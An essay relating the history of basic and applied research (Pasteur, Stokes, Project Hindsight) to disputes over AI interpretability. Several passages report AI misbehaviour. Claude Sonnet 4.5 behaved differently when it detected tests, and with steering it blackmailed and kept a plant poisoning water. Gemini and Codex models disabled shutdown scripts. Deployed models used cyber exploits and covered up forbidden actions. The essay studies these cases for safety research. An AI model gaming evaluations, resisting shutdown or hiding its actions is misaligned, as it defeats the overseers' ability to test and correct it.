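# Basic and applied research in the history of science, and what they suggest for interpretability

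## What interpretability researchers disagree about

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computation. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers that a training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Chatbots and coding agents run on such networks, so their developers often cannot explain their behaviour.

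Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a network they need to understand. Ambitious interpretability aims to fully understand how a network works, through reverse engineering or an equally complete theory. Pragmatic interpretability means choosing problems for their usefulness to AI safety, trying simple methods first, and measuring success on concrete tasks. The disagreement is partly about how science makes progress, so both sides cite history. Defenders of curiosity-driven research point to Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics or evolution before they had the theories. Their opponents reply that most progress comes from people who improve one thing at a time.

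### The inside of a network

A toy network that scores film reviews is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Its first input, *g*, is 1 if the review contains the word "good" and 0 if not, and its second input, *n*, is defined the same way for the word "not". One internal unit computes *h* = max(0, *g* + *n* − 1), and the final score is *s* = *g* − 2*h*. A review with "good" alone scores +1 (*h* = 0), while a review with "not good" scores 1 − 2 = −1 (*h* = 1).

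The numbers in the two formulas that stay the same for every review are the network's weights. (Specialists call a constant such as the −1 a bias, but training sets it in the same way.) Activations are the values the network computes for each input, here the value of *h*. A large language model has billions of weights or more and computes tens of thousands of activations at a time.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents. In the toy network, *h* represents negated praise. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The two connections into *h* and the one from *h* to the score form a circuit that turns praise into criticism. Anyone with the weights could work this out on paper, and doing so would be a small example of reverse engineering.

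On the standard account, a real network represents more features than it has units, because each feature corresponds to a direction across many units and each unit contributes to many features. Researchers call this superposition, and it means that studying one unit at a time can mislead them.

To separate the features again, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoder turns the list of activations, **a**, into a much longer list of numbers *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds an approximation **â** = *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …, where each **d** is a fixed direction from the dictionary. Training reduces the squared difference between **a** and **â**, while a penalty keeps most of the *f* values at zero. The autoencoder learns the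 features during training, and researchers infer what each one stands for from the texts that activate it. Some difference between **a** and **â** always remains, and this approximation error comes up repeatedly in the dispute.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to read a property from a model's activations. For the toy network, the rule "*h* above ½ means negated praise" would work as a probe. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it.

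Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector (a list of numbers, one for each unit) to its activations or subtracting it from them. Subtracting 1 from *h* while the toy network processes "not good" raises the score from −1 to +1.

### Google DeepMind gives up on full reverse engineering

The ambitious aim had prominent backers in 2025. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared the goal to a very accurate MRI scanner that would fully reveal the inner workings of a model, and wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was moving away from that aim. In September the podcast host Robert Wiblin summarized an interview with Nanda by saying that the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead". On 1 December Nanda and seven colleagues published *A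 Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explained why the team had stopped pursuing near-complete reverse engineering.

Their leading example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that Anthropic released in 2025. Before the release, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misalignment (roughly, behaviour that goes against what the developers intend) and measured a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at detecting tests, and when it detected one, it chose the most ethical action available. An Anthropic team under Jack Lindsey partly removed this effect by steering. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how the researchers subtracted the activations for a prompt like "you are talking to a real user" from those for a prompt like "you're in a test" to get a vector for test awareness. When they subtracted that vector from the model's activations as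 it ran, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%.

The case is good evidence that researchers repaired a broken safety test while understanding very little of what went on inside the model. They got the vector from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better. The 8% figure is less certain, because a vector for test awareness might also represent other concepts, and subtracting it could then cause some of the bad behaviour it appears to uncover. The DeepMind researchers doubt that this happened with Sonnet 4.5, but they treat it as a confounder that anyone using the method has to check for.

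The team had several reasons for changing course. Models now show behaviour that safety researchers could once only speculate about, so researchers can study it experimentally. Ambitious work, including the team's own, had made disappointing progress. Most existing techniques also struggle with the behaviour that matters most today, where a large model acts over many steps in a complicated environment and writes long chains of reasoning.

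Google DeepMind also lists technical obstacles to a complete account of any modern network. Features may be spread across several layers as well as many units. A model that calls tools and rereads its own output runs a far more complex algorithm than a single pass through the network. The approximation error of sparse autoencoders shows no sign of going away. When an experimenter disables one component, others compensate for it (self-repair), so the experiment gives a misleading picture of what the component was doing. Researchers could instead build models that are interpretable from the start, but the team sees no sign that this will become cheap enough for the most capable systems.

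The team also wants its work to pay off within about ten years. It gives extra weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, will arrive within two to five years. They say they would want short feedback loops even if they had twenty years, because they think long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps. They write that basic science without clear milestones "feels like fumbling in the dark".

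Nanda and his colleagues propose that researchers begin with a goal that nobody can test yet, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, instead of aiming for full understanding. Researchers would then measure progress on a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal. Nanda denies that this is applied interpretability. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, provided that they start somewhere promising and check after a fixed period, ideally two weeks, whether they can validate their findings on an objective task.

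The paper's recommendation is milder than the word "pivot" suggests. The paper calls reverse engineering one bet among several, does not rule out its success, and argues only that the next researcher to enter the field would probably do more good elsewhere. But it also proposes judging ambitious work by what it achieves on tasks, the same standard it applies to everything else, and many people on the ambitious side would not accept that standard.

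### Leo Gao's defence

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), noting that the views were not necessarily those of OpenAI's interpretability team.

Gao argues first that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to tell apart explanations that predict the same behaviour. The hard case is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims and behaves well for strategic reasons. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each run yields a little information, and the programmer can build up a wrong picture. A debugger shows the program's state directly and exposes many false assumptions at once.

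Gao's other main argument is that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so researchers need knowledge that applies beyond them. Someone who fixes software by toggling settings until it works has no idea when the fix will fail, but someone who knows why it works can expect it to last longer, or at least expect some warning before it breaks. Gao writes that many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

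Gao answers the charge that ambitious work lacks feedback with two kinds of measurement. To test an explanation of when a feature is active, a researcher can simulate the activations it predicts, substitute them for the real ones, and see whether the model's performance drops. To test an explanation of a circuit, the researcher can disturb whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant and again look for a drop. Gao concedes that no current technique scores above zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones. He still sees progress, citing his own team's work on training small models with very few connections, which yields much simpler circuits than researchers had found in 2022. He also concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible", but defends the attempt as a big bet that would be very valuable if it succeeded.

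One commenter on Gao's post took up that concession and argued that full human understanding is unattainable in any useful sense. If the goal is a person who can answer any question about the system, no human mind can hold enough, because reality is very detailed and AI systems absorb much of that detail. If the person only has to answer one question at a time, and can take as long as needed, they still need all the detail to be certain of the answer, because they must show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it. A defender might settle for good arguments that fall short of proof. The commenter thought self-repair made even those hard to get in practice, and asked how the ambitious programme would then differ from the pragmatic one.

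The argument is strong against claims of certainty but weaker against Gao's actual case, since a debugger is useful to programmers who will never keep a whole program in mind. The commenter liked most of the ambitious research agendas, thought many of them were more likely to apply to very different systems, and suspected that the two sides mostly agreed on what to do next. Another reader added a reason for ambition that Gao had left out. Pragmatic methods tend to find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimize against it, which rewards a model for hiding the signal, while a deeper understanding might let researchers correct the cause.

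Neither side's best evidence resolves the other's main concern. The Sonnet 4.5 result shows that partial understanding was enough once, for one model, but gives little indication of whether the same subtraction will work on a successor that represents test awareness differently. Gao's strict measurements would expose a false explanation quickly, but researchers who score zero on them cannot estimate how long it will take to pass.

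### Anthropic changes its priorities

A year later Anthropic, whose chief executive had hoped for the MRI scanner, moved in the same direction as DeepMind. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes the Anthropic team's historical focus as a long-term agenda to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year the team had turned towards research likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also taken up new basic science, which describes model cognition at several levels of abstraction instead of only at the level of small components.

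Lindsey's first reason is that safety staff need interpretability now, to explain misaligned behaviour, to catch it in training and deployment, and to anticipate how training will shape later models. The second is that the more reasoning a model does without writing it down, the more a monitor has to read from its activations. Developers have relied on reading a model's outputs and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

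Another reason is that real incidents need to be investigated. Claude and other systems have used cyber exploits against real people and organizations and tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden. Someone then has to work out what caused the model's decision and explain it to the public. Lindsey also writes that alignment training, which is meant to give a model good aims and conduct, often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

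The reasons about monitoring and incidents are based on urgency, and would hold even if full reverse engineering were possible. They show where a team with much to gain from full understanding now expects its work to be useful, but they do not settle the argument between Gao and Nanda. The field also includes more than these two camps. Barez and colleagues distinguish six orientations, including the study of how abilities form during training and attempts to have models interpret themselves.

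### Basic research, applied research and the linear model

Similar arguments are much older than neural networks, and science policy has terms for them. Basic research is done to understand something, whether or not anyone has a use in mind. Applied research is done to solve a stated practical problem. The linear model is the view that basic research comes first and leads to applied research, which then leads to technology.

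Writers usually trace the linear model to *Science, the Endless Frontier*, Vannevar Bush's July 1945 report to President Truman. Bush had directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which organized American research during the war. He wanted the government to keep paying for science in peacetime, above all in universities. His report prepared the way for the National Science Foundation, which Congress created in 1950. "Basic research is performed without thought of practical ends", Bush wrote, and he called it "the pacemaker of technological progress". He likened it to capital that practical applications must draw on. He also warned that, unless policy protects pure research, applied research drives it out when there is pressure for immediate results. The DeepMind team suspects that the opposite is true in interpretability, and that curiosity-driven work attracts more people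 than its value justifies.

Bush held only part of what later writers describe as the linear model. He believed that new technology depends on new basic knowledge, and that industry would eventually stagnate without it. This is a claim about a nation's stock of knowledge over the long run, so it allows for inventions that begin in a workshop. Bush did not describe a fixed sequence of stages or explain how a finding passes from one to the next, and he remarked that many important discoveries came from experiments with quite different purposes. The historian Benoît Godin, who traced the model's origins in a 2006 article, found only a rudiment of it in Bush's report. Industrialists, business schools and economists assembled the full sequence, from basic research to production and sales, over several decades.

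Neither side in interpretability matches these definitions exactly. Gao wants deep understanding, but of a subject he chose for its importance to safety. Nanda's team works on concrete tasks, but mostly to learn about models that do not exist yet. Both are closer to what the political scientist Donald Stokes later named use-inspired basic research, which seeks fundamental understanding of a problem chosen for its practical importance. Asking whether history favours "basic" or "applied" research would therefore miss most of their disagreement. Four narrower questions cover more of it, and any historical case can supply facts for them.

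1. Did a theory tell people what to look for? Sparse autoencoders produce long lists of features without a theory of which ones matter, so it is worth knowing how other fields fared with catalogues of that kind.
2. How quickly did practice expose errors? The DeepMind team believes that it fooled itself for months because it tracked approximation error instead of usefulness, while Gao believes that strict tests of explanations can do the same corrective work as practical tasks.
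3. How long did findings take to become useful? Lindsey's team now plans for 6 to 18 months and Nanda's for at most ten years, and a discovery that needs forty would come too late for either.
4. What survived when the object of study changed? Gao's case depends on knowledge that outlasts the current generation of models, and developers replace those models every few months.

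## Pasteur and research driven by both understanding and use

Donald Stokes chose Louis Pasteur (1822–1895) to represent use-inspired basic research. Pasteur was a French chemist whose work on spoiled drinks led to the germ theory of disease and to the first vaccines made in a laboratory. Manufacturers, farmers and ministers brought him many of his problems, and his answers often applied far outside the trade where the problem arose.

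### From sour vats to vaccines

Pasteur became dean of the new science faculty at Lille, a manufacturing town, in 1854. Two years later a local distiller named Bigo, whose son was one of Pasteur's students, asked him for help. Bigo made alcohol from beetroot juice, and some of his vats were turning sour. Pasteur visited the distillery and put samples under a microscope. According to the son's later account, he saw round globules when the fermentation was healthy and longer ones when it was about to go wrong, so a distiller with a microscope could detect a bad vat early.

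Scientists disagreed about what role the yeast globules played in fermentation. Three researchers had independently argued in 1837 that yeast is alive. But Justus von Liebig, one of the most influential chemists in Europe, held that decaying matter makes the sugar around it break down too, and that yeast helps fermentation because it is decomposing.

Pasteur's pure research gave him a reason to doubt Liebig. He had made his name with molecules that come in left-handed and right-handed forms. A solution containing only one form rotates polarized light, and Pasteur had come to believe that only living things produce one form without the other. He used this theory to decide what to look for in fermentation. Amyl alcohol, a by-product of fermentation, rotates polarized light, which suggested to him that something alive had made it. His 1857 paper on lactic fermentation explained that his research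 on molecules had led him to the subject, and the historian Gerald Geison considered that research a more important influence than Bigo's vats.

In liquids that were producing lactic acid, the acid in sour milk, Pasteur found a grey deposit of globules much smaller than yeast. When he moved a trace of the deposit to a fresh sugar solution with chalk and some yeast broth, the new solution began to make lactic acid. By 1860 he had grown yeast in water that held only sugar, an ammonium salt and the ash of burnt yeast. The yeast multiplied and the sugar fermented, even though the flask contained no decaying matter to start the breakdown Liebig described. In 1861, five years after Bigo had wanted to save his beetroot alcohol, Pasteur told biologists that life is possible without oxygen. His evidence was the organism behind the fermentation that gives rancid butter its smell.

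The theory soon became useful again. In 1863 Napoleon III asked Pasteur to investigate the diseases of French wine, and within two years Pasteur had found that brief heating to between 50 and 60 °C prevented them. Nicolas Appert, a confectioner, had already been preserving food in heated, sealed bottles since the early 1800s, and the chemist Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac had attributed his success to the lack of oxygen in the bottle. Pasteur tested that explanation by boiling broth in flasks whose long, bent necks let air in but trapped dust. The broth stayed clear for months despite the oxygen, and it spoiled once he tilted the flask so that the liquid touched the dust. He also learned that gentle heating had limits, because milk spoiled even after boiling and he had to heat it to about 110 °C. Both explanations predicted that food would keep in Appert's bottles, but only Pasteur's correctly predicted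 what would happen in an open flask, which is the kind of benefit Leo Gao expects from knowing a mechanism.

Pasteur's practical advice could also work before he understood why. From 1865 he studied a disease that was ruining French silk growers, and he advised them to examine each moth under a microscope after it had laid its eggs and to destroy the eggs if the moth contained certain shiny specks. When he first gave this advice, he believed the specks were a symptom, and he accepted only in 1867 that they were the parasite itself. He also learned from the growers' results, though each lesson took about a season. Some broods from moths without specks died too, so he concluded that he was dealing with two diseases rather than one.

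Pasteur's work on vaccines came last. Around 1880 he and his assistants found that old cultures of the chicken cholera microbe no longer killed hens, and that hens injected with them survived later injections of fresh cultures. They then weakened the anthrax microbe and tested it as a vaccine in public at Pouilly-le-Fort in 1881. They vaccinated 24 of 48 sheep and later injected all 48 with live anthrax. Two days later, the vaccinated sheep were alive and the others were dead or dying.

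About nine years after Bigo's request, growers could preserve their wine by heating it. Joseph Lister, who had read Pasteur on fermentation, published his antiseptic method of surgery after eleven years, and the anthrax vaccine took twenty-five. A funder with the ten-year horizon of Neel Nanda's team would have seen only the first of these results.

When Pasteur turned to rabies in the 1880s, he could neither see the agent nor grow it in a flask, because it is a virus. His methods from the distillery failed, but the idea of weakening an agent still applied, and he weakened this one by drying the spinal cords of infected rabbits. In 1897 Eduard Buchner showed that juice pressed from crushed yeast ferments sugar with no living cell present. Pasteur had therefore been wrong to think that fermentation requires life, but winemakers could go on heating wine as before.

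### Stokes's two questions

In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), Stokes rejected the assumption, which he traced to Vannevar Bush's report, that research moves away from use as it moves towards understanding. That assumption puts basic research at one end of a line and applied research at the other, so Pasteur, who pursued both, would have to sit at both ends at once. Stokes replaced the line with two yes-or-no questions: whether the research seeks fundamental understanding, and whether considerations of use inspire it.

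| | No use in view | Use in view |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Bohr's quadrant: pure basic research | Pasteur's quadrant: use-inspired basic research |
| **Does not seek it** | No name | Edison's quadrant: pure applied research |

Niels Bohr worked on the structure of the atom without a product in mind. Thomas Edison wanted electric lighting that he could sell, and in Stokes's telling he kept his staff from pursuing the scientific meaning of what they found. Stokes put the careful study of particular facts for their own sake in the unnamed quadrant, and his example was the bird-watcher's field guide.

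Stokes also replaced the linear model's one-way sequence from science to technology with two tracks. Understanding and technology each advance largely on their own, through pure research and product development respectively. Use-inspired basic research connects the tracks by taking problems from both existing technology and existing theory and feeding its results back into both. Pasteur's wine research fits Stokes's model well, and so does the transistor, whose inventors at Bell Labs had to work out new physics while developing it.

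### The case for Pasteur's quadrant in interpretability

*Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applies this scheme to the dispute between ambitious and pragmatic researchers. It argues that the field is repeating an old debate in the economics of innovation about how to balance science aimed at understanding with science aimed at use. Following Stokes, it proposes that basic researchers take their questions from practice but study them in the same depth as before, and that applied researchers keep investigating their questions after the first fix works. According to the paper, both groups would then innovate faster.

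It also claims, more specifically, that such research may ideally provide solutions that generalize instead of breaking easily, and that researchers would know where each solution should and should not work. Pasteur's heat treatment meets that standard, since he could explain why it suited wine and why milk needed more heating. The claim is useful because it gives a way to judge results regardless of the researcher's motives.

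Others in the field also combine the pursuit of understanding with practical aims. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), argues that deep causal theories always lead to transformative techniques and products, and in the same passage tells researchers to analyse problems that matter instead of toy ones. His "always" is hard to defend, and he grants that one may doubt a particular theory while it is new. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) starts from practical use and proposes judging interpretability research partly by what people can do with it. It asks researchers to name the problem they eventually want to solve, but keeps a place for theory with no immediate use.

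The idea has also reached industry. Goodfire, an interpretability company, announced $150 million in new funding in early 2026 at a $1.25 billion valuation. A Latent Space podcast episode with Goodfire on the state of the field included a discussion of Pasteur's quadrant, which Summify's automatic summary describes as moving back and forth between open-ended study and goal-directed development. In a later Latent Space interview, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, explained how the company chooses its research. Staff ask customers and researchers at other laboratories what is going wrong in machine learning, which is close to how Pasteur came by the wine problem, and then form a view of how to advance the field.

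Goodfire's own website fits Stokes's view less consistently. Goodfire states there that every engineering discipline has had to wait for fundamental science before it could advance. This is closer to Bush's view than to Stokes's, and Appert's bottles are a counterexample because they preserved food before anyone could explain why. Goodfire also files its papers under either "Fundamental Research" or "Applied Research", the two-way choice that Stokes wanted to abolish.

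### Which quadrant does the Sonnet 4.5 audit belong in?

The best-known success of pragmatic interpretability began, like Pasteur's fermentation work, with a practical problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was recognizing Anthropic's misalignment tests and behaving well in them.

The interpretability team first compared the model at different points in its training to see which features had grown stronger on test scenarios. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the stronger features included ones for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety". These were active when the model read emails designed to lure it into blackmail.

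The team then suppressed such features while the model ran. One test in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report published with the model, puts the model in charge of an industrial plant in a French-speaking region. Without suppression, the model pointed out that this looked like a test and refused to continue. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it went along with the scenario and kept production at its maximum, even after learning that the plant was poisoning the local water. Suppressing such features raised the measured rate of misalignment from 0% to about 8%.

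Forcing a feature down shows that it can affect behaviour, but not that it normally does. So Anthropic also ran the model without interference on 100 artificial scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, 10 times each. Researchers used an earlier version of the model because the final one mentioned being tested so often that too few other runs were left to analyse. In the runs where the model did not mention a test, the features weakly predicted whether it would behave well, accounting for a small part of the variation between runs.

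According to the system card, Anthropic did not yet understand the mechanism. Strategic deception was one possible explanation, and another was that noticing a test simply reminded the model of its ethical principles. Whichever way the team suppressed test awareness, Sonnet 4.5 usually behaved better than Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and otherwise about as well. The 8% figure therefore shows that the 0% was misleading, but not that the new model was worse than the old ones.

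People close to the work have classified it in different ways. The system card calls for more "applied interpretability research" of this kind. Google DeepMind uses it as an example of research that starts from a safety goal, and notes that its main result was an application, not an explanation. But Lindsey told the DeepMind researchers that it began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. When steered this way, the model blackmailed more.

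The audit's motives place it in Pasteur's quadrant, because Anthropic needed a working test before release and the researchers also wanted to know what was happening inside the model. Its results are closer to Edison's quadrant, because the researchers had a technique that worked but couldn't explain why. It also falls short of the position paper's standard, since nobody could say in advance which models the technique would work on. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that tests and real use appear largely distinguishable in its internal representations, but that this awareness had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. Understanding the mechanism in Sonnet 4.5 might have allowed researchers to predict that difference, or at least explain it.

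### Focused and exploratory projects

Unlike Stokes, Google DeepMind divides research by what drives a researcher's day-to-day decisions. In a focused project, the researcher first chooses a safety goal and a proxy task, then tries to solve the task. In an exploratory project, curiosity drives the decisions, and the proxy task comes at the end as a check. Both kinds of project can fall in Pasteur's quadrant.

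In a focused project that the team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang tried to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that was present in every training example, without changing the data. Several methods failed before they found one that worked, which was to remove the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. They changed methods and datasets along the way but kept nearly the same goal.

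In an exploratory project, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason step by step with the base model it came from. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. Given that first word, the base model could continue quite well. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack and only failed to do so at the right times. To test this, they generated text with the base model and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

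Lindsey trusts exploration more than the DeepMind team does, and the Sonnet 4.5 work shows why. Nobody should have aimed for the 8% result. A researcher who searched for the vector that produced the most blackmail would have learned more about the search than about the model. It was legitimate to aim at suppressing test awareness, but several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without producing any blackmail, so the team had to keep experimenting to understand what each vector did. Lindsey considers objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help before that.

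The DeepMind researchers accept this for Lindsey's team, which has unusually good judgement and is often among the first to look inside a new model. They doubt that most readers are in the same position, and advise them to extend the time limit on exploration at most once. They think good places to explore include reasoning models and real cases of deception. The DeepMind researchers hold work on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard, because the findings may not apply to larger models.

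### Can anyone choose such problems in advance?

Stokes's scheme sorts research by motive, and motives are easy to redescribe afterwards. Bigo's son remembered Pasteur coming to help with the vats, while Pasteur's own paper described him following up a question about molecules. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), by an economist who designs systems for allocating scarce places and goods, is a modern example. The economist began the work in the 1990s without knowing of Stokes, and later found that it fitted "naturally" in Pasteur's quadrant.

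Nearly any project can claim to seek both understanding and use. Gao and Nanda both fit in Pasteur's quadrant, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, another ICML position paper from 2026, objects that explanations rarely influence real work. The foundations it calls for include clearer problem statements and ways for people to act on explanations, so it is concerned with use even though it sounds like a plea for basic research.

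A related objection is that nobody pursues both aims at the same moment. On this view, Pasteur was sometimes trying to find something out and sometimes trying to make something work, and his skill was in switching between the two. Defenders of the scheme can answer that the scheme should then apply to each step of a project. The useful distinction is whether the researcher had a use in mind when starting the fundamental part, and a funder can check that by reading the proposal, before anyone knows the results.

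*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that researchers who pursue both understanding and a measurable result will end up pursuing only the result. Google DeepMind replies that the measurable task can itself test understanding. In one exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal that other researchers had to find. This is a good reply, but the exercise also illustrates the danger. The investigators had access to training data containing some obviously suspicious documents, so a sophisticated text search could find the goal without explaining the model.

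Some evidence also suggests that understanding does not always make a solution more reliable. The DeepMind team expected classifiers built on the readable features of sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. In another study, the team asked why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read the model's reasoning, concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and found that it always complied once the prompt made this clear. When the research group Palisade tried the same clarification on OpenAI's Codex models, some still occasionally resisted shutdown. The explanation was right for Gemini, but its limits became clear only when researchers tested other models.

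The hardest objection is that Stokes chose Pasteur because Pasteur succeeded. Liebig also worked on practical problems and wanted deep explanations, so he belongs in the same quadrant, but he defended his mistaken theory of fermentation for some thirty years. His ideas about plant nutrition led to a patent fertilizer in 1845, which failed because the manufacturing process, meant to stop rain from washing the minerals away, also kept plants from absorbing them. Farmers quickly found that the fertilizer didn't work, but Liebig took years to see why. Working toward a practical use exposed his error but did not prevent it.

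Some people conclude that researchers shouldn't try to choose problems by usefulness. A commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Galileo justifying astronomy by its practical benefits, or someone listing the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was. This is a fair point about breakthroughs, but it doesn't help a researcher choose between two obscure questions. *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* tries to help by grouping problems according to why interpretability should have something to contribute. It counts a technique as interpretability only if the technique relies on human understanding of the model's internal computation, which rules out a probe used purely as a black-box detector. It is easier to check whether a technique meets that condition than whether its inventor sought understanding.

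Some AI safety researchers have proposed the safety case as a more exact source of research problems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Nuclear engineers already write them. American regulators expect a new reactor design to have a theoretical chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year, and engineers estimate that chance by tracing sequences of possible failures and adding up their probabilities. They can do this because the underlying physics is well established. No comparable science exists for advanced AI, so a safety case for a powerful model would contain gaps, and each gap would be a question for basic research. For instance, a case covering many settings would need principles that hold in all of them.

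Researchers who start from a use would know which questions matter, much as Pasteur learned from Bigo that sour vats mattered, but not which of those questions they can answer. Proponents of this approach admit that they cannot predict where the research would lead. To know whether starting from a use makes success more likely, one would have to count the useful problems that good scientists worked on without result and compare them with the failures of pure research.

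## Attempts to measure what basic research returns

Nobody has fully counted how much useful technology is due to basic research, but officials, doctors and economists have tried to measure it since the 1960s. Their estimates range from almost none to most of it.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

The US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and it wanted to know what its weapons had gained from that spending. For Project Hindsight, teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite. Where they could, they compared each system with the older equipment it replaced, listed what was new, and traced each innovation back to the research behind it. They counted "events", each defined as a new idea together with the work that first tested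 it. A single component could have a long chain of events behind it.

The Project HINDSIGHT teams documented 710 events, perhaps a third to a half of what a longer search would have found, according to the project's final report (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969). They had about three months for each system and left out everything before 1945.

Two of the project's leaders, Sherwin and Isenson, had already summarized the results for scientists in *Project Hindsight* (1967). They classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. By their count, nearly 95% of events responded to a recognized defence need, and only 0.3%, or about two of the 710, came from undirected science. They defined undirected science as research outside any larger programme run by an agency with a mission, typically the work of one or two people at a university.

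The National Science Foundation, which exists largely to fund basic research, objected while the first report was still a draft, and the defence officials softened the passage on undirected research. The foundation then commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), which covers five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory), and matrix isolation, a way of studying reactive molecules by trapping them in frozen gas. The researchers set no limit on how far back they looked. They traced ferrites to crystal chemistry in 1895, and other lines of research to the 1850s. Of 341 key events, they classed about 70% as "nonmission" research, done for the sake of knowledge, 20% as mission-oriented research and 10% as development.

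### How much the look-back explains

Critics of Hindsight said at once that its 20-year window was too short, and the timing of events in TRACES supports them. Twenty years before the average innovation in that study, scientists had done about 70% of the nonmission (basic) research but only 38% of the mission-oriented research. A 20-year window therefore misses a larger share of the basic research.

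TRACES also lets us estimate how large this effect is. Out of every 100 events, 70 were nonmission research, 20 were mission-oriented and 10 were development. A 20-year window would keep 21 of the 70 and about 12 of the 20. If it kept all 10 development events, nonmission research would make up 21 of the remaining 43. So the window could have cut its share from 70% to about 50%, but not to 0.3%.

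Each study's result suited its sponsor's budget, and most of the remaining gap between them probably comes from what the two groups chose to study and how they classified it. Hindsight compared new weapons with old ones, which left out any science that both generations used. TRACES chose things that had not existed before, where more of the science was bound to be new. The TRACES teams also classified events independently under fairly loose definitions, while Hindsight counted research as directed if a mission agency had coordinated it.

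Both groups also gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted no more than an improved fuse would have. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering conceded that people who didn't know wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor, and warned readers not to draw conclusions about the value of science as a whole. Sherwin and Isenson thought that undirected science reaches engineers mainly after others have condensed it into theories, handbooks and university courses. A missile designer uses Newton's laws every day, but a team tracing what was new in the missile would not record Newton's work as an event.

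Hindsight's less famous findings are more useful for the dispute in interpretability. Many of the 20 weapons systems relied on four bodies of science: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. Most of that research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what was holding design engineers back. This is close to what Stokes later called use-inspired basic research. Research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 or more. Hindsight also found important contributions from scientists whose peers had doubted their approach, and who had to leave their group and find money elsewhere. It concluded that every field needs more than one source of funds.

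### Comroe and Dripps count medical papers

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, worried that the government would apply Hindsight's lesson to medicine. President Johnson had said in 1966 that the time had come "to zero in on the targets". In a 1976 article in *Science*, Comroe and Dripps started with the ten advances in heart and lung medicine that specialists had voted the most important of the previous 30 years, and listed 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances had required. For open-heart surgery, these included blood groups and anticoagulants. They then examined some 4,000 articles and picked 529 as essential. Of these, 41% were not aimed at any clinical problem when they were published, and 62% reported basic research.

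The second figure became famous, but it depends on an unusual definition. Comroe and Dripps called research basic if the investigator tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, even when the purpose was to treat a disease. Since only 41% of the articles were not clinically oriented, at least 21% must have been both basic and clinically oriented. Their results are stronger evidence for studying mechanisms than for doing research with no use in view.

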